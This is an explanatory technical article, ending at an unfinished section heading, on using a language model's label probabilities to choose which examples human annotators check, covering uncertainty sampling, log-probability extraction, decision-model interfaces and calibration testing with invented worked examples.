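# Using language model label probabilities to choose which examples humans should judge

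## The problem of spending a small budget of human judgments

Text annotation means labeling each text in a collection, for example by marking whether a comment is hostile or which topic a news story covers. Researchers use the labels to measure properties of the collection, and engineers use them to train and test software. People have traditionally done this labeling. A large language model can now label an entire collection at a small fraction of the cost, but it gets some labels wrong.

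Human labels cost far more than model labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid $28 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to label 25,974 German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants. Crowdworkers in the same study cost about 8.3 cents per label, so one human label per comment would have cost more than $2,000. Most projects facing this price gap have the model label everything and pay people to check a small part.

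The *pool* is the set of unlabelled examples, and the *budget* is the number of them that people can judge. The *annotator model* is the language model that labels the whole pool. A *query* is an example sent to a person for judgment. Budgets are often small compared with the pool. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), a study of regression with partly human labels, used three collections of about 3,000 to 4,300 items, with main budgets of 100, 300 and 450 items. The budget of 100 items required 500 judgments, five for each of 100 sentences from a collection of 3,575.

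The simplest way to choose which examples people judge is to draw them at random. Another is to use the probability that the annotator model can attach to each label it assigns. If low probabilities mark the labels most likely to be wrong, people can judge those examples first. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach to dividing work between people and a language model in *CoAnnotating*. *ACT as Human* (2025) describes a variant in which another model estimates the chance that each machine label is wrong, and people review likely errors until the budget runs out.

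### The active learning loop

Using a model's uncertainty to direct human effort is an older idea than the language model. *Active learning* is the branch of machine learning in which a model under training helps to select the examples that people label for it. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, gave the procedure for text in a form that is still recognisable:

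1. Build an initial classifier, a program that assigns texts to classes.
2. Apply it to every unlabelled example.
3. Ask a person to label the few examples about which the classifier is least certain.
4. Train a new classifier on all the labels so far, and go back to step 2 for as long as the person is willing to continue.

Lewis and Gale argue against random sampling because it works poorly for rare classes. If one text in a thousand belongs to the class and the budget is 500 labels, a random sample will usually contain no positive examples, and a classifier cannot learn the class from negative examples alone. Their alternative, *uncertainty sampling*, uses the classifier to estimate the probability that each text belongs to the class, then asks humans to label the texts with estimates nearest 0.5.

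Lewis and Gale tested the rule on 319,463 headlines from the Associated Press newswire, with ten rare topics as the classes. Each run began with three positive examples and then requested 996 more labels, four at a time. The resulting classifier was usually about as good as one trained on all 319,463 labels, or better. In some cases random sampling needed 500 times as many labels to reach the same level. That ratio somewhat overstates the method's advantage. Lewis and Gale pointed out that a classifier that does better with 999 examples than with 319,463 is making poor use of the larger set, and they suspected the cause was how their program selected words as features. The results also depended on the three starting examples. When these were unrepresentative, the loop took many rounds to find more positives.

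*Query by committee* measures uncertainty by disagreement among models. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed training a committee of several models on the same labelled data, then asking a person to label an example that half of them classify as positive and half as negative. Each model is a rule that fits all the answers so far. When the committee splits evenly, either answer rules out about half of the rules still possible, which is the most that one yes/no answer can do.

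The simplest illustration is a guessing game in which the player looks for a hidden number between 0 and 1 by asking whether it is above or below a chosen point. Asking about the midpoint of the remaining interval halves it each time, so twenty questions narrow it to about a millionth of its original length. Questions at random points increasingly fall outside the remaining interval, so the error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of questions. In toy problems like this, a perfect rule exists and every answer is correct. Lewis and Gale doubted that real text tasks would meet these conditions.

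Researchers kept using disagreement after the theory fell out of use. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that compare the outputs of several models, or several answers sampled from one model, and treat inconsistency as a sign of uncertainty. Such a group of models, prompts or sampled runs is called an *ensemble*. This approach doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but each example needs several model runs.

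In practice, the single-model rule, uncertainty sampling, has prevailed. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 people who work on language processing and obtained details of 33 recent active learning projects with human annotators. Uncertainty sampling was the dominant selection rule in these projects, and the most common reason for stopping was that the budget ran out.

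### When the labeller needs no training

The classifier in the original loop is weak at first and its uncertainty estimates are unreliable, which researchers call the cold start problem. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of active learning with language models, notes that a language model can overcome this problem by supplying the first labels. A pretrained annotator model can even label the whole pool before any person has judged an example, given a prompt that defines the labels.

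All the language model's uncertainty scores exist at the outset, so a project can choose its queries all at once, which removes much of the need for a loop. Zrnic and Candès (2024) call this the batch setting in *Active Statistical Inference* and consider it arguably the more practical one when a good ready-made model is available. A project may still work in rounds so that early judgments can improve the choice of later ones.

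When Lewis and Gale retrained their classifier in rounds, they observed that a deficiency in one round's classifier tended to bring in examples that compensated for it in later rounds. An annotator model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt can't be corrected this way. If it assigns a probability of 0.99 to a whole family of wrong labels, it will keep doing so no matter how many other examples people judge. A rule that queries only uncertain examples will never send these *confident errors* to a person.

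Subjective tasks cause the same difficulty in the new setting as in the old, because they strain all three assumptions behind the usual active learning loop. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) lists these assumptions: each example has a single true label, the person supplies it without error, and every judgment costs the same. In the TikTok study, agreement among the crowdworkers was only moderate, at 0.43 to 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An expert who relabelled 120 of the comments agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them. A low probability from the annotator model may therefore point to a comment that people also read in different ways, and one more person's opinion will not settle its label.

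### Three purposes for the same budget

Which examples humans should judge depends on what the judgments are for. The goal may be a clean set of labels, an estimate of some quantity, or training data for another model.

When the goal is a clean labelled set, each individual label matters. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) gives a method for this goal, which it explicitly distinguishes from fitting a model and from statistical inference. The user sets the largest tolerable share of wrong labels and the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. The method uses a sample of expert labels to find an uncertainty threshold, sends everything above the threshold to experts, and keeps the machine labels below it. After that initial sample, an expert label improves the set only if the machine label was wrong, so the rest of the budget should go to the labels most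 likely to be wrong.

Individual mistakes matter less in estimation because they can cancel out, but consistent bias matters much more. Suppose a researcher uses a model to estimate what share of comments is hostile. If the model's false alarms and misses are equal in number, the estimate is exactly right, even if there are hundreds of each. If the model consistently makes more of one error than the other, the estimate is wrong, and labelling more comments with the same model does not help. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, found that treating machine labels as if people had made them could produce highly inaccurate estimates, with confidence intervals that often missed the true value.

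Their remedy is to choose the texts for human judgment partly at random. Each text has a known chance of being chosen, its *inclusion probability*, which is higher where the model's confidence suggests a larger error. The estimate then weights each human correction to account for that chance. Across studies of politeness, stance and media bias, this reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25%. The choice has to be partly random because people must see some of the confident labels to correct any bias in them. The reduction is not guaranteed, since poor uncertainty scores can make estimates of this kind too noisy (*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, 2025).

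When judgments are used for training, a judgment is valuable to the extent that it improves the model trained on it, so the uncertainty that matters is mainly that model's. It may be a small classifier with quite different weaknesses from the annotator model's. Hakimi and colleagues compared four selection rules with random choice for training such classifiers on up to 530 labels, and none was reliably better. The rule closest to Lewis and Gale's came out ahead most often, but narrowly. With human labels, its average score over the rounds was 0.658, against 0.647 for random choice. A language model had already filtered the pool down to comments about immigration, which probably left less room for selection to improve the results, and Hakimi and colleagues caution that the results might differ with an unfiltered pool.

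In the same study, training on GPT-5.2's labels for 24,774 comments produced better classifiers than training on 3,800 human labels for three of the four base models tested, at roughly a tenth of the cost. The researchers still relied on 1,200 comments with several human labels each to compare the classifiers. In a project like theirs, the budget for human labels may be better spent on a test set than on a training set.

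Judgments gathered for one purpose can mislead when reused for another. If people judge only the least certain labels, the error rate they find will normally be well above that of the whole pool. Lewis and Gale wrote in 1994 that estimating a classifier's effectiveness from a non-random sample would require new methods.

### Calibration and ranking ability

All of these uses depend on the model's confidence, which can be good in one respect and useless in another. *Calibration* is the match between the stated probability and how often the labels are right. Among the labels that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. *Ranking ability* is the tendency of right labels to receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet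 that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. The AUROC is the share of such bets that win, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives an example of a model that is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help choose which examples humans should judge. The model assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every label and is right 70% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.5 because no label looks more doubtful than any other. A model can also rank labels well but be poorly calibrated. For example, adding the same amount to every confidence of a calibrated model preserves the ranking, but the confidences no longer match how often the model is right.

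If a project sends people the lowest-confidence labels first and stops when the money runs out, the model's probabilities only need to rank the labels by how likely they are to be wrong. Calibration matters when the project uses the probability values themselves, for instance to predict how many errors remain among the labels that nobody checked.

Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that a model will direct human effort well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. It also simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the figure was still about 28%. In annotation, the withheld right answers correspond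 to labels that humans check even though they were already correct. These values may not carry over from recalling facts to choosing between fixed labels, but mediocre ranking would still waste human judgments.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also say that active learning routinely relies on confidence scores without checking them. A team that wants to use an annotator model's probabilities therefore has to test them on its own task.

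### A running example

Every number in this example is invented. An online platform has a pool of 10,000 comments and needs a yes/no label for whether each one breaks the platform's policy. An annotator model has labelled all of them. The staff can judge 500, or 5% of the pool. To keep the arithmetic simple, each comment has one right label and the staff always find it.

The table groups the comments by *top-label probability*, the probability of the label that the model chose. With only two labels, this cannot fall below 0.5.

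| Top-label probability | Comments | Error rate | Wrong labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99 and above | 6,000 | 2% | 120 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 2,500 | 8% | 200 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 7.2% | 720 |

The platform can fill in the first two columns as soon as the annotator model finishes. It can learn about the other two only from human judgments, and its budget allows 500 of them.

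## Obtaining a probability for each label

The first column of the platform's table comes from the annotator model's output. A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks a token. Some providers return these probabilities with the text, usually as their natural logarithms, called *log-probabilities*. A log-probability of 0 means a probability of 1, −0.69 means a probability of one half, and more negative values mean less likely tokens.

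### From log-probabilities to label probabilities

Six steps lead from these values to a label probability:

1. Fix the label set. Every example must fit exactly one label, so some projects need an extra label such as "unclear".
2. Give each label a code that is a single token, such as "0" or "1".
3. Write a prompt that defines the labels and asks for the code alone, and request the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
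4. Raise *e* to the power of each log-probability, which turns it back into a probability.
5. Keep the codes of the allowed labels and discard all other tokens.
6. Divide each remaining probability by their sum, so that together they make 1.

Digits are convenient codes for labels. For example, *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), a study of content moderation, used the integers 0 to 3.

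For one comment in the running example, the model returns a log-probability of −0.36 for "1" (the comment breaks the policy) and −1.61 for "0" (it doesn't). These numbers are again invented. Exponentiating them gives probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20. The other 0.10 is on tokens that are not label codes, such as "Yes" or an opening quotation mark. Dividing each probability by their sum, 0.90, gives label probabilities of 0.78 and 0.22, which puts the comment in the 0.70 to 0.90 row of the platform's table.

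With two labels, the result depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities. The gap here is 1.25, and 1 / (1 + *e*^−1.25) is again 0.78. The amount of probability assigned to other tokens does not affect the result, which is the main reason to rescale.

In *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024) compared this gap with the raw probability of the top token. They had three models label texts for stance, ideology and the framing of gun violence, then sorted the labels from least to most confident. They scored each ordering by the area under a curve that plots the share of wrong labels found against the share of all labels checked. A random order scores about 50. The gap averaged 64.2 and the raw probability 57.9, although the gap did better in only six of the nine pairings of model and task. The raw probability did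 worst with GPT-4o on ideology, scoring 42.4, which is below a random order. GPT-4o often gave its label token a low raw probability even on items that looked easy by the other measures.

### Least confidence, margin and entropy

Three formulas each turn a set of label probabilities into one uncertainty score. In these formulas, *p*₁ is the highest label probability and *p*₂ is the second highest.

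- *Least confidence* is 1 − *p*₁.
- The *margin* is *p*₁ − *p*₂. A small margin means high uncertainty.
- *Entropy* is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over all labels and measured in bits. It is 0 when one label has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum when all labels are equally likely. That maximum is 1 bit for two labels and about 1.58 bits for three.

The comment above has a least confidence of 0.22, a margin of 0.56 and an entropy of 0.76 bits.

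With two labels, all three scores put the examples in the queue in the same order. The second probability is 1 − *p*₁, so the margin is 2*p*₁ − 1, and entropy falls steadily as *p*₁ rises from 0.5 to 1.

With three labels they can disagree. Suppose that the platform adds the label "unclear" and that three comments receive these invented probabilities:

| Comment | Label probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
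|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.46 |
| B | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
| C | 0.48, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 1.52 |

Least confidence would rank A first for human judgment, the margin would rank B first, and entropy would rank C first. The margin depends only on the two most probable labels and is smallest when they are nearly tied. Entropy rises when the probability spreads over many labels, even if one is much more probable than the others. If the goal is clean labels, least confidence has the most direct meaning, because for a calibrated model it equals the chance that the chosen label is wrong.

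### What distorts the number

A label's probability depends on the prompt, the codes and the interface as well as the comment. It can be distorted when several wordings have the same meaning, because the model divides probability among them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC". If only "computer" is an allowed answer, the probability the model gives "PC" isn't counted towards it. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this loss by subtracting the probability of each allowed answer from the total probability of that answer and its synonyms, then adding up the differences.

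According to the same paper, competition among wordings cannot change the chosen label if the probability outside the allowed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two. In the worked comment, 0.10 lies outside and the gap before rescaling is 0.50, so the label cannot change. The uncertainty score can still change, because the top-label probability would be 0.70 if all of the 0.10 belonged to wordings of "0" and 0.80 if it all belonged to wordings of "1".

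It is therefore worth saving the sum from step 6 for every example. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found that instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, nearly always put more probability on the relevant tokens than their base versions did. GPT-4o reached 1.00 on some tests. Farr and colleagues saw low values from GPT-4o on their own tasks, so the sum evidently varies with the task and the prompt. A low sum across many examples suggests a problem with the prompt.

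When a label has several tokens, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Longer labels therefore tend to score lower. The first token also can't distinguish labels that begin alike, such as "not hostile" and "not relevant". If an interface returns probabilities only at each position in the text the model generated, it doesn't provide the full product for the other labels. Using a single-token code for each label avoids these problems.

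Codes introduce their own bias, because a model may give a higher probability to "1" than to "0", or to the first option than to the second, whatever the comment contains. The project measures this bias with a content-free prompt, which keeps the instructions but replaces the comment with filler such as "N/A". It divides each label's probability on real comments by its probability on the filler, and rescales the results. Holtzman and colleagues correct for competing wordings in a similar way, by reweighting each option according to its prior probability in the context of the task.

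Suppose the filler gives 0.60 for "1" and 0.40 for "0". For the worked comment, 0.78 / 0.60 is 1.30 and 0.22 / 0.40 is 0.55, which rescale to 0.70 and 0.30. The correction shifts the gap between the two labels' log-probabilities by the same amount for every comment. A comment that first scored 0.60 for "1" now scores 0.50, the point of greatest uncertainty. Without the correction, a rule that queries the comments nearest 0.50 would select the wrong comments.

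The filler is not always neutral, though. A comment that reads "N/A" plainly breaks no policy, so a model that answers "0" may be judging it correctly. Another way to remove a preference for one code is to label each comment twice, swapping the meanings of the codes the second time, and average the two gaps. The preference cancels if it adds the same amount both times, but labelling takes twice as much computation. Swapping the order of the labels in the prompt does the same for a preference for one position. Once people have judged some comments, their labels can be used to recalibrate the probabilities more directly.

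### When the first token and the answer disagree

Many studies read the label probabilities at the first token of the reply. This works only if the reply starts with the label. An instruction-tuned model may open with "Sure" or a refusal, and the most likely label at that token may not match the answer that follows. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with written answers on multiple-choice questions and found that the scores heavily misrepresented the answers. The scores also varied more with prompt format and favoured particular options more strongly than the written answers did. The paper's greatest concern was sensitive topics, where models often refuse, and hostile comments are such a topic.

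*Look at the Text* (2024) tested how well first-token answers and written answers withstand changes to the question. Written answers were more robust, except in Mistral, the one model whose first tokens matched its text. Both papers recommend reading the answer from the text. That works for researchers who only want the model's answer, but a written label alone doesn't give a probability. A project can get both the label and its probability by finding the token in the reply that spells the label and taking the probabilities at that position. It should also count how often the most likely label differs from the written one.

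The probability a model gives to its first token can have little to do with whether its answer will be right. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced Google's Gemma 4 31B to start its solutions to maths problems with tokens other than its most likely one. In the base version, the share of correct solutions fell from 70% with the most likely first token to 55% with the twentieth most likely. The instruction-tuned version gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995, yet it solved about as many problems when forced to start with a different one. Because these tokens began worked solutions, the finding applies more to prompts that let the model write something before its label than to prompts that ask for only a code.

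### Short lists and temperature

Interfaces usually return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. The limit was five in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), now archived. A later forum thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, contains a working request for twenty from GPT-4.1 nano. If a label's code is missing from the list, its probability is unknown but cannot exceed the lowest one returned. For example, suppose "1" has probability 0.98, "0" is missing and the last token on the list has 0.001. Normalized over the two labels, the probability of "1" is at least 0.98 / 0.981, or about 0.999. Such bounds are good enough for two labels, but with thirty topics and five returned tokens, entropy calculated from the list leaves out part of the distribution.

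*Temperature* is a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. The software divides the model's scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. In the worked comment, a temperature of 0.5 would turn 0.78 into 0.92, and a temperature of 2 would turn it into 0.65. An interface may report the probabilities from before or after this step. A team can find out which by sending the same comment at two temperatures and comparing the returned values. Temperature also affects which label the model writes. At a temperature of 1, the model would write "0" for this comment about one time in five, so the project should use the label with the highest probability instead of the written one.

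### Reasoning before the label

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This can improve the label, but it makes the label's probability a poor measure of doubt. The model computes that probability given all the preceding text, including its own reasoning. If the reasoning concludes that the comment is a threat and breaks the policy, "0" gets almost no probability. The label's probability then measures how well the label follows from that reasoning, and leaves out the uncertainty about which line of reasoning the model would write.

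The relation between the two quantities is exact:

P(label | comment) = Σ P(reasoning | comment) × P(label | comment, reasoning)

When a model reasons before choosing a label, the probability it gives that label depends on its chain of reasoning. A single run gives the probability for only one chain. Averaging the probabilities from several independent runs estimates the label's overall probability across all the chains the model could produce, which is the value needed to choose examples for human judgment.

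In an invented example, the platform runs the model ten times on one comment. Seven runs end in "1" and three in "0", each with a probability of 0.99 for the label written. Each run looks almost certain, but the average probability of "1" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.14, and takes ten times as much computation as a single run. The temperature must also be above zero so that the runs can differ.

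Averaging recovers only the uncertainty that makes the runs differ. If the model misreads a slang term the same way every time, all ten runs will agree and the average will stay near 1. There is little evidence on how much reasoning affects confidence in annotation, but Bachar and colleagues found that it inflated confidence and harmed calibration, and they left the scores derived from it out of their reported results.

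### Which models return log-probabilities in late 2026

The strongest models tend to be reasoning models, but according to OpenAI's documentation, log-probabilities are available only when reasoning is off. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026 without support for log-probabilities or custom temperatures. *Using GPT-6* says that, across the GPT-6 family, developers must remove both settings from their requests unless the reasoning effort is "none", an option some models don't have.

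| Model | Release in 2026 | Runs without reasoning | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | No | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 22 | Yes | Only without reasoning |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | Yes | Only without reasoning |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29 | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 26 | Yes | Only without reasoning |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 17 | Not stated in the changelog | Not stated in the changelog |

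Requests for log-probabilities can fail even when the documentation says they are supported. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested earlier models in March 2026 with reasoning turned off. They received the log-probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives often failed on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted log-probabilities as a confidence signal for labels got an empty list whenever the request enforced a fixed JSON format. Asking for a bare code in plain text avoids the empty list. Missing alternatives are tolerable when there are only two labels. If the chosen code has a raw probability of 0.70, the other can have at most 0.30, so the top-label probability lies between 0.70 and 1, and is close to 0.70 if tokens other than the two codes have little probability.

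Other providers set their own limits, and these change. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum that is at least a year old, Jiri_Podivin learned that Gemini models did not yet return log-probabilities through the OpenAI-compatible interface. A team that runs an open-weight model itself avoids these limits and can read the probability of every token in the vocabulary.

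### Decision models

Since the autumn of 2026, several companies have sold models that return a probability directly. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) presents these *decision models* as a tool for problems that don't require generated text. OpenAI's version, the Decisions API, runs on GPT-6 Luna and became generally available in October. The user defines a question and its allowed answers. One of the three answer types is an estimate of the probability that a condition is true (*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). Box, which stores and manages business documents, uses the API to classify them and sends lower-confidence cases to reviewers. *Cortex AI Functions*, from the data company Snowflake, suggests the same use for Snowflake's own decision model.

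According to Willison (2026), in *Release*, OpenAI charges 10 cents per million input tokens for the service and nothing for output. If each comment took 300 tokens, including the instructions (an invented figure), the platform could score all 10,000 comments in its pool for 30 cents.

It is less clear how finely these probabilities distinguish one comment from another. Willison asked whether a photograph contained any mammals and got a probability of 0.0. According to *What Gemini Decision 1 means for AI classification* (Owen, 2026), Willison later reported that OpenAI's model and a rival called Jev return only 1.0 or 0.0 to yes/no questions, while Google's Gemini Decision 1 gave graded values such as 0.92. If that held in general, a project could not use probabilities from OpenAI's model or Jev to decide which of its thousands of labels to check first.

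Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, had a different experience. They asked six decision models, including OpenAI's and Jev, to read 100 records of conversations with an apartment-leasing agent and give the probability that each contained a failure. OpenAI's model separated failures from passes best, and they then chose a cut-off for its scores, which would make little sense if it returned only two values. The difference may be that Willison's questions were easy. A team can check this for its own task by scoring a few hundred examples and counting the distinct values.

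Graded scores can still be poorly calibrated, so Husain and Saha advise against trusting the default cut-off of 0.50. They tune the cut-off on human-labelled records.

If a project's preferred model provides neither log-probabilities nor a decision interface, the project can use that model to assign the labels and an open-weight model to compute probabilities for the same examples. These probabilities measure the open-weight model's uncertainty, so they are useful only to the extent that the same examples are difficult for both models. The project can also prompt the preferred model for a confidence estimate, or run it several times on each example and count how often the labels agree.

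## Testing whether the probabilities are good enough to guide selection

A project that has a probability for every label still has to test whether the labels with low probabilities tend to be wrong. How strict the test must be depends on how the project will use the probabilities.

### What each use requires

Sending people the least certain labels requires only that the probabilities rank the labels well. If the platform in the running example squared every top-label probability, the same 500 comments would still come first in the queue.

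A rule that weighs the cost of checking a label against the cost of an error works reliably only if the probabilities are correct. Suppose the platform has no fixed budget, a judgment costs 10 cents and a wrong label costs $10 (these figures are invented). Checking a comment pays off if its label has more than a 1% chance of being wrong. The 6,000 comments in the top band have an average probability of 0.995, which implies an error rate of 0.5% and a loss of $300 if nobody checks them. Checking them all would cost $600, so under the rule nobody does. But their true error rate is 2%, so leaving them unchecked costs $1,200.

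Poor label probabilities do less harm when the platform estimates a total from a sample with known inclusion probabilities. The platform can count the comments that the model marks as breaking the policy, then correct that count using the errors people find in the sample. It adds 1/π for each violation the model missed and subtracts 1/π for each comment the model wrongly marked, where π is the comment's probability of being included in the sample. The corrected count is unbiased as long as every π is known and above zero. If the platform draws each comment independently, the variance of the corrected count is the sum of 1/π − 1 over all the comments the model labeled wrongly.

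With π = 0.05 for every comment, the variance is 720 × 19 = 13,680, so the standard error is 117 comments. Making π proportional to the square root of the error rate implied by the model's probabilities lowers the standard error to 105 for the same expected number of judgments. If the model had given the top band a probability of 0.9999, with the same 120 errors, the standard error would be about 190. The estimate would still be unbiased, but much less precise than one from a plain random sample.

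Discarding the uncertain examples is riskier. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had GPT-5-nano rate whether about 4,000 sentences from US central bank minutes favoured tighter or looser policy. They then measured how this stance moved with inflation. The slope was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's labels. Keeping only sentences with a stated confidence above 90 moved the model's slope further from the human result, to 0.026.

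### Overconfidence that changes the order

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that a strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged. With two labels, uniform overconfidence is a transformation of this kind. A lean towards one label is not, because it raises the model's confidence in some labels and lowers it in others. The two comments below have invented probabilities:

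| | Comment X | Comment Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model's label | 1 (breaks the policy) | 0 (doesn't) |
| Calibrated top-label probability | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Uniform overconfidence (odds squared) | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Lean towards "1" (odds of "1" doubled) | 0.82 | 0.67 |

X's label is more doubtful than Y's. Uniform overconfidence still puts X first in the queue for human judgment, but the lean toward "1" puts Y first. Across a whole pool, that lean would send people too many correct "0" labels and too few wrong "1" labels.

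With three or more labels, even uniform overconfidence can change the order of the examples. In the earlier three-label table, comment B had probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and comment C had 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. Squaring and rescaling them gives top-label probabilities of 0.51 for B and 0.63 for C, so C's label now looks safer than B's.

### The test

The test needs a random sample of the pool, drawn without regard to confidence.

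1. Have people label the sample without seeing the model's labels.
2. Sort the sample into bands by top-label probability. For each band, compare the average probability with the share of labels that are right. This is a *reliability table*.
3. Average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of examples. The result is the *expected calibration error* (ECE).
4. Calculate the AUROC.
5. Work out the error rate in each band separately for each label.

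In symbols, with *n*<sub>b</sub> of the *n* examples in band *b*:

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *n*) × |share right in *b* − average probability in *b*|

If people labelled the platform's entire pool, the reliability table would look like this:

| Average probability | Share right | Gap | Share of pool | Contribution to ECE |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.60 | 0.0090 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.030 | 0.25 | 0.0075 |
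| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The top band contains 120 errors, four times the 30 its probabilities imply. The ECE is still low, at 0.017, because ECE measures gaps in percentage points, and the gap in this band is only 1.5 points.

ECE can also be low for useless scores, such as the constant confidence described earlier. It would be zero if the model gave every comment a probability of 0.928, the model's overall accuracy. The *Brier score* guards against this by averaging the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counting a right label as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The constant confidence has a Brier score of 0.067, and the platform's model has 0.059.

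The AUROC of the platform's table is 0.79, counting two comments in the same band as a tie. A person who reviews the least certain band finds a wrong label in 40% of the comments, compared with 7.2% of comments drawn at random.

The choice of bands affects the ECE. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes a variant in which every band holds the same number of examples. This suits annotator models, whose probabilities cluster near 1. Ten bands of equal width would put 8,500 of the platform's comments into one band, whereas ten bands with equal numbers of comments would divide those 8,500 among eight or nine.

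Step 5 shows whether the model leans towards one label. For example, the 2% error rate in the top band could come from 57 errors among 5,700 "0" labels and 63 errors among 300 "1" labels. The "1" labels would then be wrong 21% of the time at a probability of 0.99 or more, which is a higher error rate than in the band from 0.70 to 0.90.

### How many labels the test needs

The next table gives 95% intervals for each error rate in the running example, using Wilson's method, which works well with small counts. The intervals assume that the sample contains the bands in proportion to their size and that its error rates are as close as possible to the true rates.

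| Top-label probability | Implied error rate | True error rate | Interval with 100 labels | Interval with 500 labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99 and above | 0.5% | 2% | 0.3–8.9% | 0.9–4.3% |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 5% | 8% | 2.2–25.0% | 4.4–14.1% |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 20% | 20% | 5.7–51.0% | 11.2–33.0% |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 40% | 40% | 11.8–76.9% | 23.4–59.3% |
| Whole pool | 5.6% | 7.2% | 3.4–13.7% | 5.2–9.8% |

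A sample of 100 is just enough to show that the least certain band is worse than the most certain one. It is too small to show that the top band is overconfident, because the interval for that band still includes the 0.5% error rate that the probabilities imply. A sample of 500 is large enough, but it would use the platform's whole budget. Small projects can therefore usually check the ordering, but not the calibration of their most confident labels.

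The AUROC is also imprecise in small samples, because they contain few wrong labels. A sample of 100 labels includes about seven wrong ones, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.97. With 500 labels, 36 of them wrong, the interval is about 0.72 to 0.87.

Random noise in a band also increases the ECE on average, because the ECE adds up absolute gaps. In the running example, the true ECE is 0.017, but the measured ECE would average about 0.04 with 100 labels and 0.026 with 500. ECE values from samples of very different sizes therefore aren't comparable.

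Human mistakes also affect the measured error rate. If the staff mislabelled 2% of comments, a top band with no model errors would still appear to have an error rate of about 2%, so it is worth having a second person review the model's confident labels that the first person rejected.

### What post-training does to calibration

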